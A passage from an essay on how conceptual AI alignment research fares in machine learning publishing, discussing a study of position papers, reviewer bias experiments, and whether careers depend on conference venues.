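Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 191 papers said explicitly what observation would undermine its position. This seems to support the sceptics, but most of the papers were about benchmarks and measurements, so the omission is a habit of the whole format, not just of conceptual work. The language model also judged that every paper contained a testable claim. Yang and colleagues recommended that authors add a sentence stating the test, which would take a conceptual author very little effort. For example, an author who distinguishes four kinds of deference could write that the distinction fails if no system can show one kind without the others.

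Their other main recommendation, which is harder for conceptual authors to welcome, is to give researchers something to build on, such as a method or a set of proposed experiments. Yang and colleagues compared the 2025 papers with a few that had changed the direction of machine learning, and noticed that the influential ones usually did this. Their closest example to a pure position paper is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda, which proposed experiments for each problem. They chose these examples by hand, so they can't show that agendas need such additions to succeed. Requiring them would also be a version of the pressure that conceptual researchers complain about. But the addition can be as small as a plan for a measurement, and it gives experimental readers a reason to care.

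Reviewers may reject good conceptual work because they are biased against it or because they are unsure how to judge it. A conference could test for both by repeating the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, and comparing the results across the contribution types that NeurIPS introduced in 2026. If both committees rejected theory or concept papers more often than experimental papers that later proved equally useful, that would be evidence of bias. If the committees mainly disagreed with each other, the problem would be uncertainty, and more reviewers with the right background would help.

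### Careers without formal papers

Another reply to the complaint is that publication rules don't matter much, because AI companies, non-profits and funders reward good conceptual work wherever it appears. The preprint *Risks from Learned Optimization* shows that work can be influential without being published at a conference. Yang and colleagues counted Richard Sutton's short online essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research among the works that changed machine learning.

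These examples don't show that an unknown author could do the same, since Sutton was already famous in the field. Companies also care about venues. Cortes and Lawrence, one of whom worked at Google, wrote in 2021 that companies had begun to count publication at top conferences in performance reviews. They warned against using it to judge individuals, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision makes a large difference to a researcher's total publications.

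Citation counts and review scores can't show whether publishing in a particular venue helps someone get a job. That would take data such as what each applicant to an alignment organisation had published and whether they got an offer. Alumni data from training programmes could help if it recorded whether each person did conceptual, theoretical or experimental work. It would also have to include people who left the field, because a list of successful alumni alone couldn't show whether publishing on a forum had helped them. Even with complete records, the effect of a venue would be hard to isolate, since mentors and coauthors can also help a researcher get hired.

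One reply to Recht's post shows how much the credential can matter to someone without such contacts. A young researcher in India wrote that people there still treat a NeurIPS or ICML paper as the highest honour, and that only about ten papers from Indian universities had got into NeurIPS in 2025. Hearing Recht call the process a lottery left the commenter feeling "broken". The comment isn't about alignment, but theoretical and conceptual work should be attractive in that situation because it doesn't need the large computing budgets that the commenter lacked. A researcher there who chose such work would still need a venue that local committees recognise.
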